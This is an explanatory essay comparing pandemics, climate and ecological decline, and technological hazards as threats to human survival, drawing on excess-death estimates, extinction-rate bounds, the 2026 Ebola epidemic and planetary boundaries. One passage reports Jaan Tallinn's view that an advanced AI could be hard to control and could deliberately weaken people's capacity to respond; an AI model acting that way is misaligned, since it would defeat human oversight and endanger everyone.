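# Pandemics, ecological decline and technological hazards compared as threats to human survival

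## What does it mean to threaten humanity's long-run existence?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers in this field compare dangers as different as pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These are hard to compare because some are killing people now, while others have so far done far less harm, or none, but might kill everyone.

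In April 2020, during the first year of COVID-19, Jaan Tallinn named AI, biology and "unknown unknowns" as the three risks he thought most likely to wipe out humanity. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and invested early in the AI company DeepMind, was speaking on *Jaan Tallinn*, an episode of the Manifold podcast. He did not list climate change, and he called COVID-19 a "minimum viable global catastrophe", one of the mildest that the world could be having. He later told CNBC that climate change would not become an existential threat unless events took some unforeseen turn, according to *These are the 3 existential threats for humanity*, a Greek news report published by Protothema in May 2021.

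In *Death by Algorithm?*, a November 2020 article for Project Syndicate, computational social scientist Dirk Helbing and business ethics professor Peter Seele argued that big data, AI and digital technology had left the world "surprisingly ill-equipped" for both climate change and the pandemic. In the full text, which The ASEAN Post reprinted, they objected that people who try to optimise the world with data reduce its complexity to a single index. They wanted redundancy, a diversity of solutions and decentralised organisation instead, so that societies could absorb shocks and recover.

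The two sides hardly answered each other, because Tallinn was thinking about what could kill everybody, while Helbing and Seele were thinking about what a society needs to get through its existing problems. By "existential threats", Helbing and Seele meant a class of problems that the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals partly cover. Much of the dispute over whether COVID-19 or climate change is "existential" comes from these two uses of the word, so the definitions have to come first.

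### Degrees of catastrophe

Most of the field starts from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he used a similar definition but referred to *premature* extinction and the loss of potential for *desirable* development.

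On this definition, a catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone. An inescapable worldwide tyranny would qualify, even if the population stayed at eight billion. However, IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* observes that the term more often refers to extinction alone, and cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example.

"Global catastrophic risk" is looser still. Broadly, it means a risk of serious harm worldwide, though some authors add a threshold, such as the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. Whether COVID-19 qualifies depends on the definition. Tallinn thought that the pandemic "totally qualifies" as a global catastrophe. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) compared the definitions in use and concluded that neither COVID-19 nor the influenza of 1918–1920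 qualifies, because on the strict reading a global catastrophic risk has to threaten human survival or civilisation as a whole. COVID-19 also falls short of the 10% threshold. In April 2020, Tallinn roughly estimated that if the virus infected nearly everyone and killed 1% of those infected, about 1% of humanity would die. That is some 80 million people, a tenth of the threshold, even if the world did nothing to stop the spread.

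It helps to separate four degrees of severity.

| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Serious harm worldwide, but most institutions hold | The Black Death, which killed perhaps a tenth of the people then alive |
| Recoverable collapse | A large and lasting loss of population, institutions and technical capacity, which later generations make good | The fall of the western Roman Empire (a regional case, as no worldwide one exists) |
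| Unrecoverable collapse | The same losses, but the survivors never rebuild | A nuclear war after which humanity stays at a stone-age level for good |
| Extinction | No human beings remain | The impact of an asteroid more than 10 km across |

Even these examples fit imperfectly. The Black Death meets the 10% threshold although it never reached the Americas, and medieval Europe lost at least a quarter of its people without its civilisation coming close to collapse. This is some evidence that societies can withstand very heavy losses, but it is weaker evidence about modern societies, which depend on electricity, fertiliser and long supply chains.

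A collapse is an existential catastrophe, as extinction is, only if humanity cannot recover from it. Yet a recoverable collapse and an unrecoverable one might look exactly alike when they happen. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, and he put moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity in the same class. (He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor.) He was less sure about the survivors of an all-out nuclear war. If it returned them to a stone-age way of life, he could not say whether they would be any harder to wipe out than other animals. Nobody has observed a worldwide industrial society collapse or measured how long rebuilding takes, so anyone who sorts a hazard into one class or the other is reasoning from regional history and guesses about what survivors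 could do.

### Surviving and living well

Tallinn described mere survival using an image from the mathematician Andrew Critch. Each condition that matters to life, such as temperature or humidity, is one axis of a space. The state of the Earth traces a line through this space over time, and people can survive only while the line stays inside a narrow tunnel of livable conditions.

Sustainable existence is a more demanding idea. It concerns whether humanity can go on living well within the limits of its environment, without using up the soils, waters and stable climate on which later generations will depend. Huggel and colleagues distinguish threats to survival, basic human needs and well-being, and count only the first two as existential. They allow that the subject under threat can be a person, a community, a state or humanity. Sea-level rise can therefore be an existential risk to a small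 island state without being one to humanity. COVID-19 harmed most people's well-being, but it was a matter of survival for those it killed.

Sustainable existence covers all of these levels, and it is different from survival. A civilisation that lived within its environmental limits might still die out because of an asteroid or an engineered virus, while one that had ruined its fisheries and farmland might keep a few billion people alive in poor conditions for a very long time. Helbing and Seele were concerned with sustainable existence when they asked why the world still had no circular economy, one that reuses its materials, nearly fifty years after *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of how growth runs up against finite resources. Tallinn's list concerns survival, so it can be right and still leave their question unanswered.

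### The parts of a risk

Disaster specialists break a risk into four parts. The *hazard* is the thing that can do damage. *Exposure* is how many people, and how much of what they depend on, the hazard can reach. *Vulnerability* is how badly it hurts those it reaches, and *capacity to respond* is what people can do to limit the damage and recover. The scheme was developed around floods and earthquakes, but it can be applied more widely. *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), places existential risk and technological hazards within the Sendai Framework, the 2015 UN agreement on reducing disaster risk.

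In the COVID-19 pandemic, the hazard was a virus. Exposure was enormous because travellers carried it between crowded cities within days. Vulnerability varied with age, illness and the number of hospital beds. In Gronlund's *Jaan Tallinn* (2020), an interview from that spring, Tallinn said the capacity to respond would require contact-tracing and isolation tools that officials could deploy quickly, and an advance agreement to speed up clinical research by accepting different safety trade-offs from those of normal times. Because exposure, vulnerability and the response all change how many people the same virus kills, ranking hazards by deadliness alone does not rank the risks they pose.

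With AI, the hazard may be harder to separate from people's capacity to respond to it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), Tallinn argued that synthetic biology can produce pandemics but cannot strategise, which gives people some advantage, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI might be very hard to control. If he is right, an AI could deliberately weaken people's capacity to respond, which a flood or virus cannot do.

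The same breakdown shows why "natural" and "technological" are matters of degree. A natural pandemic begins with a pathogen that arose outside a laboratory, but Bostrom pointed out that travel, the food trade and city life may make such a pandemic more likely than ever before. He also described an accident that falls near the middle of the range. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice altered mousepox, a natural disease, and produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Climate change follows from ordinary atmospheric physics, but the extra greenhouse gases come from engines, power stations and farms. Even an asteroid's effects are not purely natural if a space programme could have diverted it and nobody funded one. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI count as technological hazards because the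 hazard itself, and not only its spread or its victims' vulnerability, would not exist without the technology.

### Harm under way and harm that may come

Epidemiologists can count deaths and ecologists can count lost species, even if they disagree about the totals, because those harms have already happened. A possible future harm has only a probability, which someone has to judge. Bostrom explicitly meant subjective probability, the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. His example was the first atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Later knowledge showed this to be physically impossible, but the physicists were not certain in 1945, so on his account the risk was real. Tallinn calls their report on the question, LA-602, the first piece of existential-risk research. The report is a good answer to the view that such worries are science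 fiction, but it is also a reminder that some of them will prove unfounded.

Climate change is both a present harm and a long-run threat, since it hurts people today and may do much worse later. COVID-19 also belongs in both categories, because it has killed people and is a warning about a deadlier successor. Humanity learned to manage plagues, fires and earthquakes by trial and error. Bostrom's central worry was that this method fails for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the first error. Tallinn admitted that even he found it hard to *feel* worried about a danger with no precedent. He hoped that the experience of the pandemic would make governments keener to prepare for rare and very large disasters.

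### Expected harm

To compare a recorded harm with a merely possible one, analysts often calculate expected harm by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose hazard A has a 50% chance of killing 2 million people this century, a 10% chance of killing 20 million, and otherwise kills nobody. Hazard B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise does nothing.

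- Expected deaths from A: (0.5 × 2 million) + (0.1 × 20 million) = 3 million
- Expected deaths from B: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

B will almost certainly never happen, yet its expected toll is more than twice that of A. This is the case for taking remote catastrophes seriously while nearer ones are killing people. If the probability of B is instead 1 in 10,000, its expected toll drops to 800,000, well below that of A. The two expected tolls are equal when the probability of B is about 1 in 2,700. Nobody can measure the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in ten thousand for an event that has never occurred, so the ranking depends on a judgement that nobody can check by calculation. Tallinn's confidence about climate change relied on figures of this kind from the philosopher Toby Ord.

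The sum also leaves out anyone not yet born. Counting the generations that extinction would prevent makes B far larger, but whether to count them is a moral question that estimates of probability cannot settle.

The risk with the largest expected harm does not automatically deserve the most effort. Bostrom noted that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if human action can make it much more or less probable. Tallinn weighs problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and AI also came first for him by those criteria. He had another reason to work on AI before biology: removing all biological risk would leave the risk from AI, while safe and powerful AI could probably help reduce biological risk. That argument would hold even if the two hazards were equally dangerous, but it assumes that safe and powerful AI would arrive before an engineered plague.

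Helbing and Seele's criticism of single indices in data-driven optimisation also applies to expected harm. If hazard B has a probability of 1 in 2,700, its expected toll is 3 million deaths, the same as hazard A's. This comparison leaves out the fact that B would kill everyone, while nearly 8 billion people would survive the worst that A can do and could prepare for the next time.

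## Could a natural pandemic end humanity, and what does COVID-19 show?

By the end of 2021, governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. The real toll was much higher, because many people died untested and many countries do not register every death. Statisticians get round this by estimating excess deaths, meaning the number of people who died of any cause minus the number who would have died in the same period without a pandemic. The figure includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it is net of those who lived because lockdowns prevented road accidents and ordinary influenza. (Scientists and governments still dispute whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, but the count is the same either way.)

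In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, first estimated 18.2 million for those two years and lowered its figure to 15.9 million in 2024. The Economist magazine continued its estimates past 2021 and put the total at about 27 million by late 2023, with a range of 18 to 33 million. The estimates differ partly because The Economist covered a longer period, and partly because each team used different methods to project the deaths of a normal year and to fill in data for countries with poor records. Poor records can make a large difference. In India, the WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths, roughly ten times the official count, and the Indian government rejected the method.

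By the WHO's estimate, COVID-19 killed about 0.19% of humanity in two years. For the influenza of 1918–1920, *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 20 to 100 million deaths and uses 32 million. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses from influenza, puts the world population at the time at about 1,830 million. On those figures, the influenza killed 1.7% of humanity, nine times COVID-19's share. The Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of humanity, some fifty times COVID-19's share.

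### What limits a pathogen's reach

To end humanity, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and then kill almost all of them or leave them infertile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) reviewed the possible causes of human extinction in *Extinction of the human species* and found no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to cause it alone. But they think disease could contribute in combination with other disasters. Infectious disease played a part in 3.7% of the known extinctions of other species between 1500 and 2008.

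A pathogen that spreads from person to person needs hosts who live long enough to pass it on. Suppose each infected person infects one other every two days. If the illness lasts ten days, each case causes five more. If it kills within three days, each case causes an average of one and a half, and modest precautions can reduce that number below one, so that the epidemic dies out. Strains that kill quickly therefore tend to leave fewer descendants.

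The best-known test of this trade-off is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Strains that killed more slowly displaced it within a few years, but the most common of these still killed most infected rabbits. Natural selection favours the strains that spread best, even if they are highly lethal.

The trade-off also weakens when infection spreads before the host falls ill. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but only after about ten years. Ebola can still spread after the patient dies, from the body to mourners. And a pathogen with several host species can wipe out one of them while surviving in the others, which is roughly how a skin fungus has driven some 90 amphibian species to apparent extinction.

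Differences in immunity are another obstacle to a pandemic killing everyone. About 1% of people of European descent carry two copies of a gene variant that blocks most strains of HIV, and many more people have some protection from past infections. A population that has never been exposed to a disease or a related one can have very little protection. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after European colonists brought their diseases. Several diseases arrived one after another, and war, forced labour and hunger made them worse. No other large human population has come as close to the death rate that extinction would require, and about a tenth survived.

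Some people live in places that a pathogen has trouble reaching. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Several Pacific states kept COVID-19 out until 2022. But the virus had reached a Chilean base in Antarctica by December 2020, because even very remote places depend on ships and aircraft. If these stopped coming, a small community that had escaped the disease might be unable to feed itself, or its children might not find enough partners.

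People also act to stop outbreaks. In 2026 the Bundibugyo virus, one of the rarer types of Ebola, spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo and crossed into Uganda. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised Uganda for controlling the virus quickly, with no new cases after 16 July, while the epidemic of the same virus in Congo was still growing fast. War, distrust of officials and late detection can all cause a response that works in one place to fail in another.

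These limits can fail together. A pathogen that spread for months without causing symptoms would partly escape the trade-off between lethality and spread, reach isolated communities before they knew to close their ports, and go unnoticed by health services during that time. No known natural pathogen combines such long symptomless spread with near-total lethality and easy airborne transmission. This is reassuring, although people have studied pathogens closely for little more than a century.

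### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

Human survival itself goes back much further. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural hazards taken together, including those that nobody has thought of. Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is the same in every year, call it *p*, then the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 200,000 of them is

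(1 − *p*)^200,000

When *p* is 1 in a million, this probability is 82%, so humanity's survival is unsurprising. It falls to about 10% when *p* is 1 in 87,000, and to less than one in a million when *p* is 1 in 14,000. Because higher risks make our survival less likely, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude with modest confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Those limits are about 1 in 870 and 1 in 140 per century.

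The 10% is the chance that humanity would have lasted this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year. To estimate how likely the risk is to be that high, one would also need to judge how plausible such a risk was before considering how long humanity has survived.

A longer record gives a tighter limit:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk at which survival has a 10% chance | Yearly risk at which survival has a one-in-a-million chance |
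|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The lower rows also depend on the assumption that earlier human species faced roughly the same risks as our own. Several of those species died out, some probably because of *Homo sapiens*.

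A sceptic can object that humanity's record of survival could hardly have looked any different. Only a species that survives long enough to invent fossil dating can study its own past. If that always takes a very long time, every species that does it will have a long history, however dangerous its world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second random event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past, and counting only the histories in which that moment comes before extinction. In their simplest version, that moment has the same chance of arriving each year. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the ability to do science after a million. Nearly all such species die out before they can do science. The rare exceptions typically develop it after only about 1,000 years, so they too would have a short history. A record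 of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high risk of extinction.

The correction therefore has a ceiling. In the extreme case, where science hardly ever arises, the chance of seeing our record becomes

(1 + 200,000*p*) × e^(−200,000*p*)

This falls to 10% when *p* is about 1 in 51,000, compared with an uncorrected limit of 1 in 87,000. The near-certain limit changes only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

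The reply fails if science could not have developed earlier. If it needed a fixed 195,000 years, for example, every surviving observer would see at least that much history, and we could learn almost nothing from the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because it rules out any chance of an earlier start. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is fair evidence about art and tools but weaker evidence about science, which also seems to need farming and cities. Farming arose independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so the climate may have partly determined the timing.

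Better support comes from evidence that depends little on whether humans survived to collect it. The highest cited estimate of the yearly extinction risk for a typical mammal species is about 1 in 560,000. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to interpret, since one estimate has them recurring every 17,000 years, close to the near-certain upper limit on the rate of human extinction. But people in southern Africa lived through the biggest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, so an eruption on that scale doesn't necessarily cause human extinction.

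### Why the record says less about pandemics

This reasoning applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Asteroids strike as often as they ever did, but the conditions in which diseases spread have changed greatly. For most of the past 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered bands. Measles needs a population of several hundred thousand to keep circulating, so a disease like it could not have persisted. Farming brought people into daily contact with herd animals and later led to crowded towns. Aircraft now carry infections between continents within a day.

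The same formula gives looser limits on the yearly risk if only the more recent record counts. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving that long if the yearly risk were 1 in 5,200. The limit rises to 1 in 220 for the roughly 500 years since ships connected the continents, and to 1 in 43 for a century of mass travel. Limits this loose are nearly useless, because surviving such short periods can't by itself show that the risk is low, though it doesn't show that the risk is high either.

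Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the point about travel but partly answer it. For natural disease to carry a yearly extinction risk of more than 1 in 1,000 today, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest limit in the table. Most of that risk would then be of our own making. Vaccines, clean water and a much larger population also reduce the risk. The risk researcher Seth Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, cautions that we cannot tell from the record how an old threat would interact with the fragile systems of a modern civilisation. The case against extinction by a natural pandemic therefore rests more on the biology of disease than on the length of the record.

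### How often do extreme epidemics happen?

Epidemics far too small to cause extinction are common enough to study statistically. Marani and colleagues compiled 395 from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. They stopped at 1945 because they wanted epidemics that had run their course without vaccines or effective drugs. They calculated an epidemic's *intensity* by dividing the number of deaths by its duration in years and by the world population at the start. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

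Severe epidemics were rarer than mild ones, but among the more severe, an epidemic ten times as intense was still about a fifth as likely. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that there is no typical size beyond which epidemics stop. The shape of the distribution of intensities stayed much the same over the centuries, while the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the shape fixed, let the number vary, and calculated how often an epidemic at least as intense as a given one should occur.

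| Intensity | Deaths per thousand people per year | Average interval at the 2000–2019 rate of new epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, from reported deaths | 0.33 | 59 years |
| COVID-19 without countermeasures | 2.63 | 209 years |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years |

They based the first row on 3.55 million reported deaths in 72 weeks. For the second they multiplied the intensity by eight, since detailed modelling suggested that an unchecked epidemic would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. An interval of 209 years gives a 38% chance of at least one such event in a lifetime of 100 years:

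1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 ≈ 0.38

This 38%, now the study's best-known figure, refers to the uncontrolled version of COVID-19, though it is easily mistaken for the chance of another pandemic like the one that happened. For the pandemic that happened, the interval depends on how one counts the dead. The WHO's excess deaths imply an intensity of nearly 1 per thousand per year, which puts the interval between 59 and 209 years.

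The estimates also depend on how often new diseases emerge. Marani and colleagues calculate that if the rate tripled, which they think environmental change could cause, the interval between epidemics like that of 1918 would shrink from 400 years to 127, and the lifetime chance of an uncontrolled COVID-19 would double to 76%. The past century offers a rough check on these estimates. *Global health 2050*, a report on halving premature death, counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than either.

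Extrapolating the fat tail all the way to extinction would be a mistake. At the present rate of new epidemics, extending the line from 1918 to a disease that killed everyone within a year gives one such event in about 16,000 years. A species that had always faced those odds would have had only a few chances in a million of lasting 200,000 years. The rate of new epidemics was surely lower for most of that time, but the line also probably bends downwards somewhere beyond the data, because of the limits described above, and nobody knows where. The data are good evidence that something worse than COVID-19 will come, but they don't show whether it could kill everyone.

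### What COVID-19 revealed about institutions

The scientific response to COVID-19 was unusually fast. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and the British regulator authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Some of the speed was luck, since laboratories had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing the messenger-RNA method that several of the vaccines used. A vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen might take much longer.

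Rich countries bought most of the early doses. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20% of the people in each country it supplied by the end of 2021, but many poor countries fell well short. The Imperial College team estimated that vaccination would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if all of them had reached the target.

Coordination was worse. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and an independent panel later called the following month lost because so many governments waited to see what would happen. Once the danger was clear, they competed for masks and ventilators and banned exports. The economists Noy and Uher observe in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (2022) that practically every country was unprepared.

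None of this shows that governments would respond as badly to a far deadlier disease. People who saw a third of their neighbours dying would probably stay at home without an order. But nurses, lorry drivers and power-station staff would have the same reason to stay at home, and COVID-19 never really tested whether food and electricity supplies would continue if they did.

### The Pandemic Agreement

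The WHO's member states tried to learn from COVID-19, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly. It is not yet in force, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing".

Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The two sides of this exchange distrust each other over who must deliver first. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously. Nobody could then tell which companies owed developing countries anything. Those countries would be handing over the data with no guarantee of getting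 the vaccines, which is a reasonable fear after what happened with COVID-19 vaccines.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 they agreed to ask for up to another year, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports. In September they were still discussing basic matters, including the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). In November they reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they meet that date, national ratifications will take longer.

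### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

Meanwhile, the Ebola epidemic in Congo has been testing existing institutions. By 29 November 2026 the country had 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to WHO figures in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more people, with over 11,000 deaths. About half of the people with confirmed infections in Congo have died, a far higher share than with COVID-19. Yet the deaths amount to less than one in a million of the world's people. Ebola spreads through direct contact with body fluids, not through the air as COVID-19 does, which largely explains why it has killed so many fewer people.

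Within Congo, the response has struggled from the start. When the authorities announced the outbreak in mid-May, 43 people had already died, according to AP's *Ebola Outbreak Remains Out of Control in DR Congo* (2026). The epidemic passed 1,000 cases within 40 days of the start of the response. The outbreak that began in 2018 took about 235 days to do so, according to Mediafax's *Cea mai gravă epidemie de Ebola din istoria statului Congo* (2026). In mid-November, more than 80% of new cases were still among people health workers had not been monitoring as contacts. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 people who died over three weeks did so outside treatment centres, and people dying outside these centres can easily infect their families.

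Much of the trouble comes from war and problems with the response rather than from the virus itself. There is fighting in the worst-hit provinces, and the WHO has verified at least 94 attacks on health care since May, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026). Health workers have gone on strike over months of unpaid wages. AP also reports that the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, has raised concerns about more than $700 million in unaccounted-for Ebola aid. Its head, Jean Kaseya, called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026).

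According to a joint statement by UN and African agencies in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), responders have brought most of the early Ebola epicentres under control and expanded testing from two laboratories to more than two dozen. But new cases continued at 400 to 500 a week as the disease moved into other areas.

The licensed Ebola vaccine targets a different type of the virus and does not reliably protect against this one. Researchers are testing several candidates, including one from Oxford University and the Serum Institute of India and another from Moderna. Vaccinators reportedly began giving an experimental vaccine to patients' contacts, and to the contacts of those contacts, on 30 November, more than six months after the authorities declared the outbreak. They will still need to find these people, and in parts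 of eastern Congo health teams cannot safely reach the villages where the contacts live.

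## Could ecological decline destroy civilisation?

Ecological decline threatens civilisation mainly by reducing food, water and habitable land. It includes climate change, biodiversity loss, pollution and the degradation of land, water and oceans. The damage builds up over decades, and people cannot reverse much of it within a lifetime. An epidemic, by contrast, usually ends within a few years, and the survivors keep their farmland, rivers and climate.

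### The condition of the planet in 2026

In the first nine months of 2026, the Earth's surface was about 1.47 °C warmer than in 1850–1900, the usual pre-industrial baseline, according to *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) by the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO). WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) reported that sea level was the highest since satellite measurements began in 1993. Single years are a poor guide to the trend because natural swings move heat between the ocean and the air. One such swing, El Niño, which warms the tropical Pacific, may reach record strength by December. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimated that human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and rising by 0.27 °C per decade. At that pace, human-caused warming will pass 1.5 °C, the stricter of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, in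 about 2030.

Under current policies, warming could reach 2.8 °C by 2100 and continue after that, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures reported in *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (Mail & Guardian, 2026). Delivering every national climate pledge would lower this to 2.6 °C, and meeting the net-zero targets as well would lower it to about 2.1 °C. Even on UNEP's most favourable path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century. It then has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100, provided that people remove some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Another UNEP report, published seven weeks earlier, gave 2.6 °C for current policies (Anderson, 2026, *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*), so the tenths of a degree in these projections are uncertain.

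Species losses are harder to count. Biologists have documented roughly 900 extinctions since 1500. In 2019 IPBES, the UN-backed scientific panel on biodiversity, estimated that a million species were at risk. It took an estimate of about 8 million species on Earth and assumed that 10% of insects and 25% of all other species were in danger. Most of those species have no scientific name, so the million is an extrapolation from better-studied groups. Damage to whole ecosystems is easier to see. Between January 2023 and September 2025, heat severe enough to bleach coral affected 84.4% of the world's reef area, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken*.

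### What it means to cross a planetary boundary

A planetary boundary is a proposed limit on one human pressure on the Earth system. Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. Humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries, according to the latest annual assessment, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026). Four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, loss of species and working ecosystems, overloading of land and water with nitrogen and phosphorus, and release of synthetic substances such as plastics. The other three, for land use, fresh water and ocean acidity, are in a zone of increasing risk, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*. The ozone layer and the global load of airborne particles remain within their limits.

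To set a boundary, the scientists choose one or two measurable quantities, called control variables, for each process. Their reference is the Holocene, the relatively stable period of some 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. They then estimate the range in which a dangerous threshold might lie and, as a precaution, put the boundary at the safe end of that range. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million (ppm) and the high-risk zone begins at 450. *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord*, an article on the 2026 assessment in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling, reports a present level of 426 ppm. Climate change is nonetheless in the high-risk zone because its second control variable, the extra heat that human activity traps, is much further past its limit.

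Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed the 350 ppm boundary in about 1988. The world's population has since grown from about 5 billion to more than 8 billion, and people live longer on average. Crossing a boundary therefore does not mean that collapse will soon follow, and the assessment describes it as a risk that grows with the size and duration of the breach. But 38 years without collapse are only weak evidence of safety, because oceans and ice sheets take centuries to respond fully to the heat they have already absorbed.

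Some of the boundaries depend on values as well as measurements. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (McLaughlin and Beck, 2025) describes how Rockström and others later tightened the climate guardrail from 2 °C to 1.5 °C to be fairer to the people most exposed, although their estimate of the physical threshold had not changed. The paper cites critics who object that a narrow group of experts chose the limits without consulting governments or civil society, and that none of the 29 original authors came from the global South. This is a fair complaint about who decides how much risk is acceptable, but it does not make the pressures any smaller. Biodiversity poses a further problem because nobody has found a global threshold for it.

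To know whether civilisation could fail, then, one has to look at what would actually happen to people.

### Harvests that fail together

Wheat, rice, maize and soybeans supply about two-thirds of the calories people eat, and a few regions grow most of the exports. A poor harvest in one region does little damage when the others can make up the shortfall. Harvest failures in several regions in the same year are more dangerous because exporting countries may then stop selling.

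From 1876 to 1878, a very strong El Niño brought drought to India, northern China and Brazil at the same time. Between 30 and 60 million people died, or 2 to 4% of humanity, which is a larger share than the 1918 influenza killed. Much of the death toll had political causes, since merchants in British India kept exporting grain during the famine. In 2010, a heatwave destroyed about a third of Russia's wheat, the government banned exports, and the world wheat price roughly doubled within months, but there was no global famine.

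In climate models, joint failures become much more common as the world warms. In 2018, Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues calculated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than 10% of their crop in a given year. It was close to zero in the climate of the time, 7% with 2 °C of warming and 86% with 4 °C. They assumed that farmers would keep planting the same varieties in the same places, which farmers would surely stop doing after the first few disasters. According to Anderson, UNEP's September report projects that food production could be 14% lower by 2050 if emissions are high, with tens to hundreds of millions of people at risk of malnutrition.

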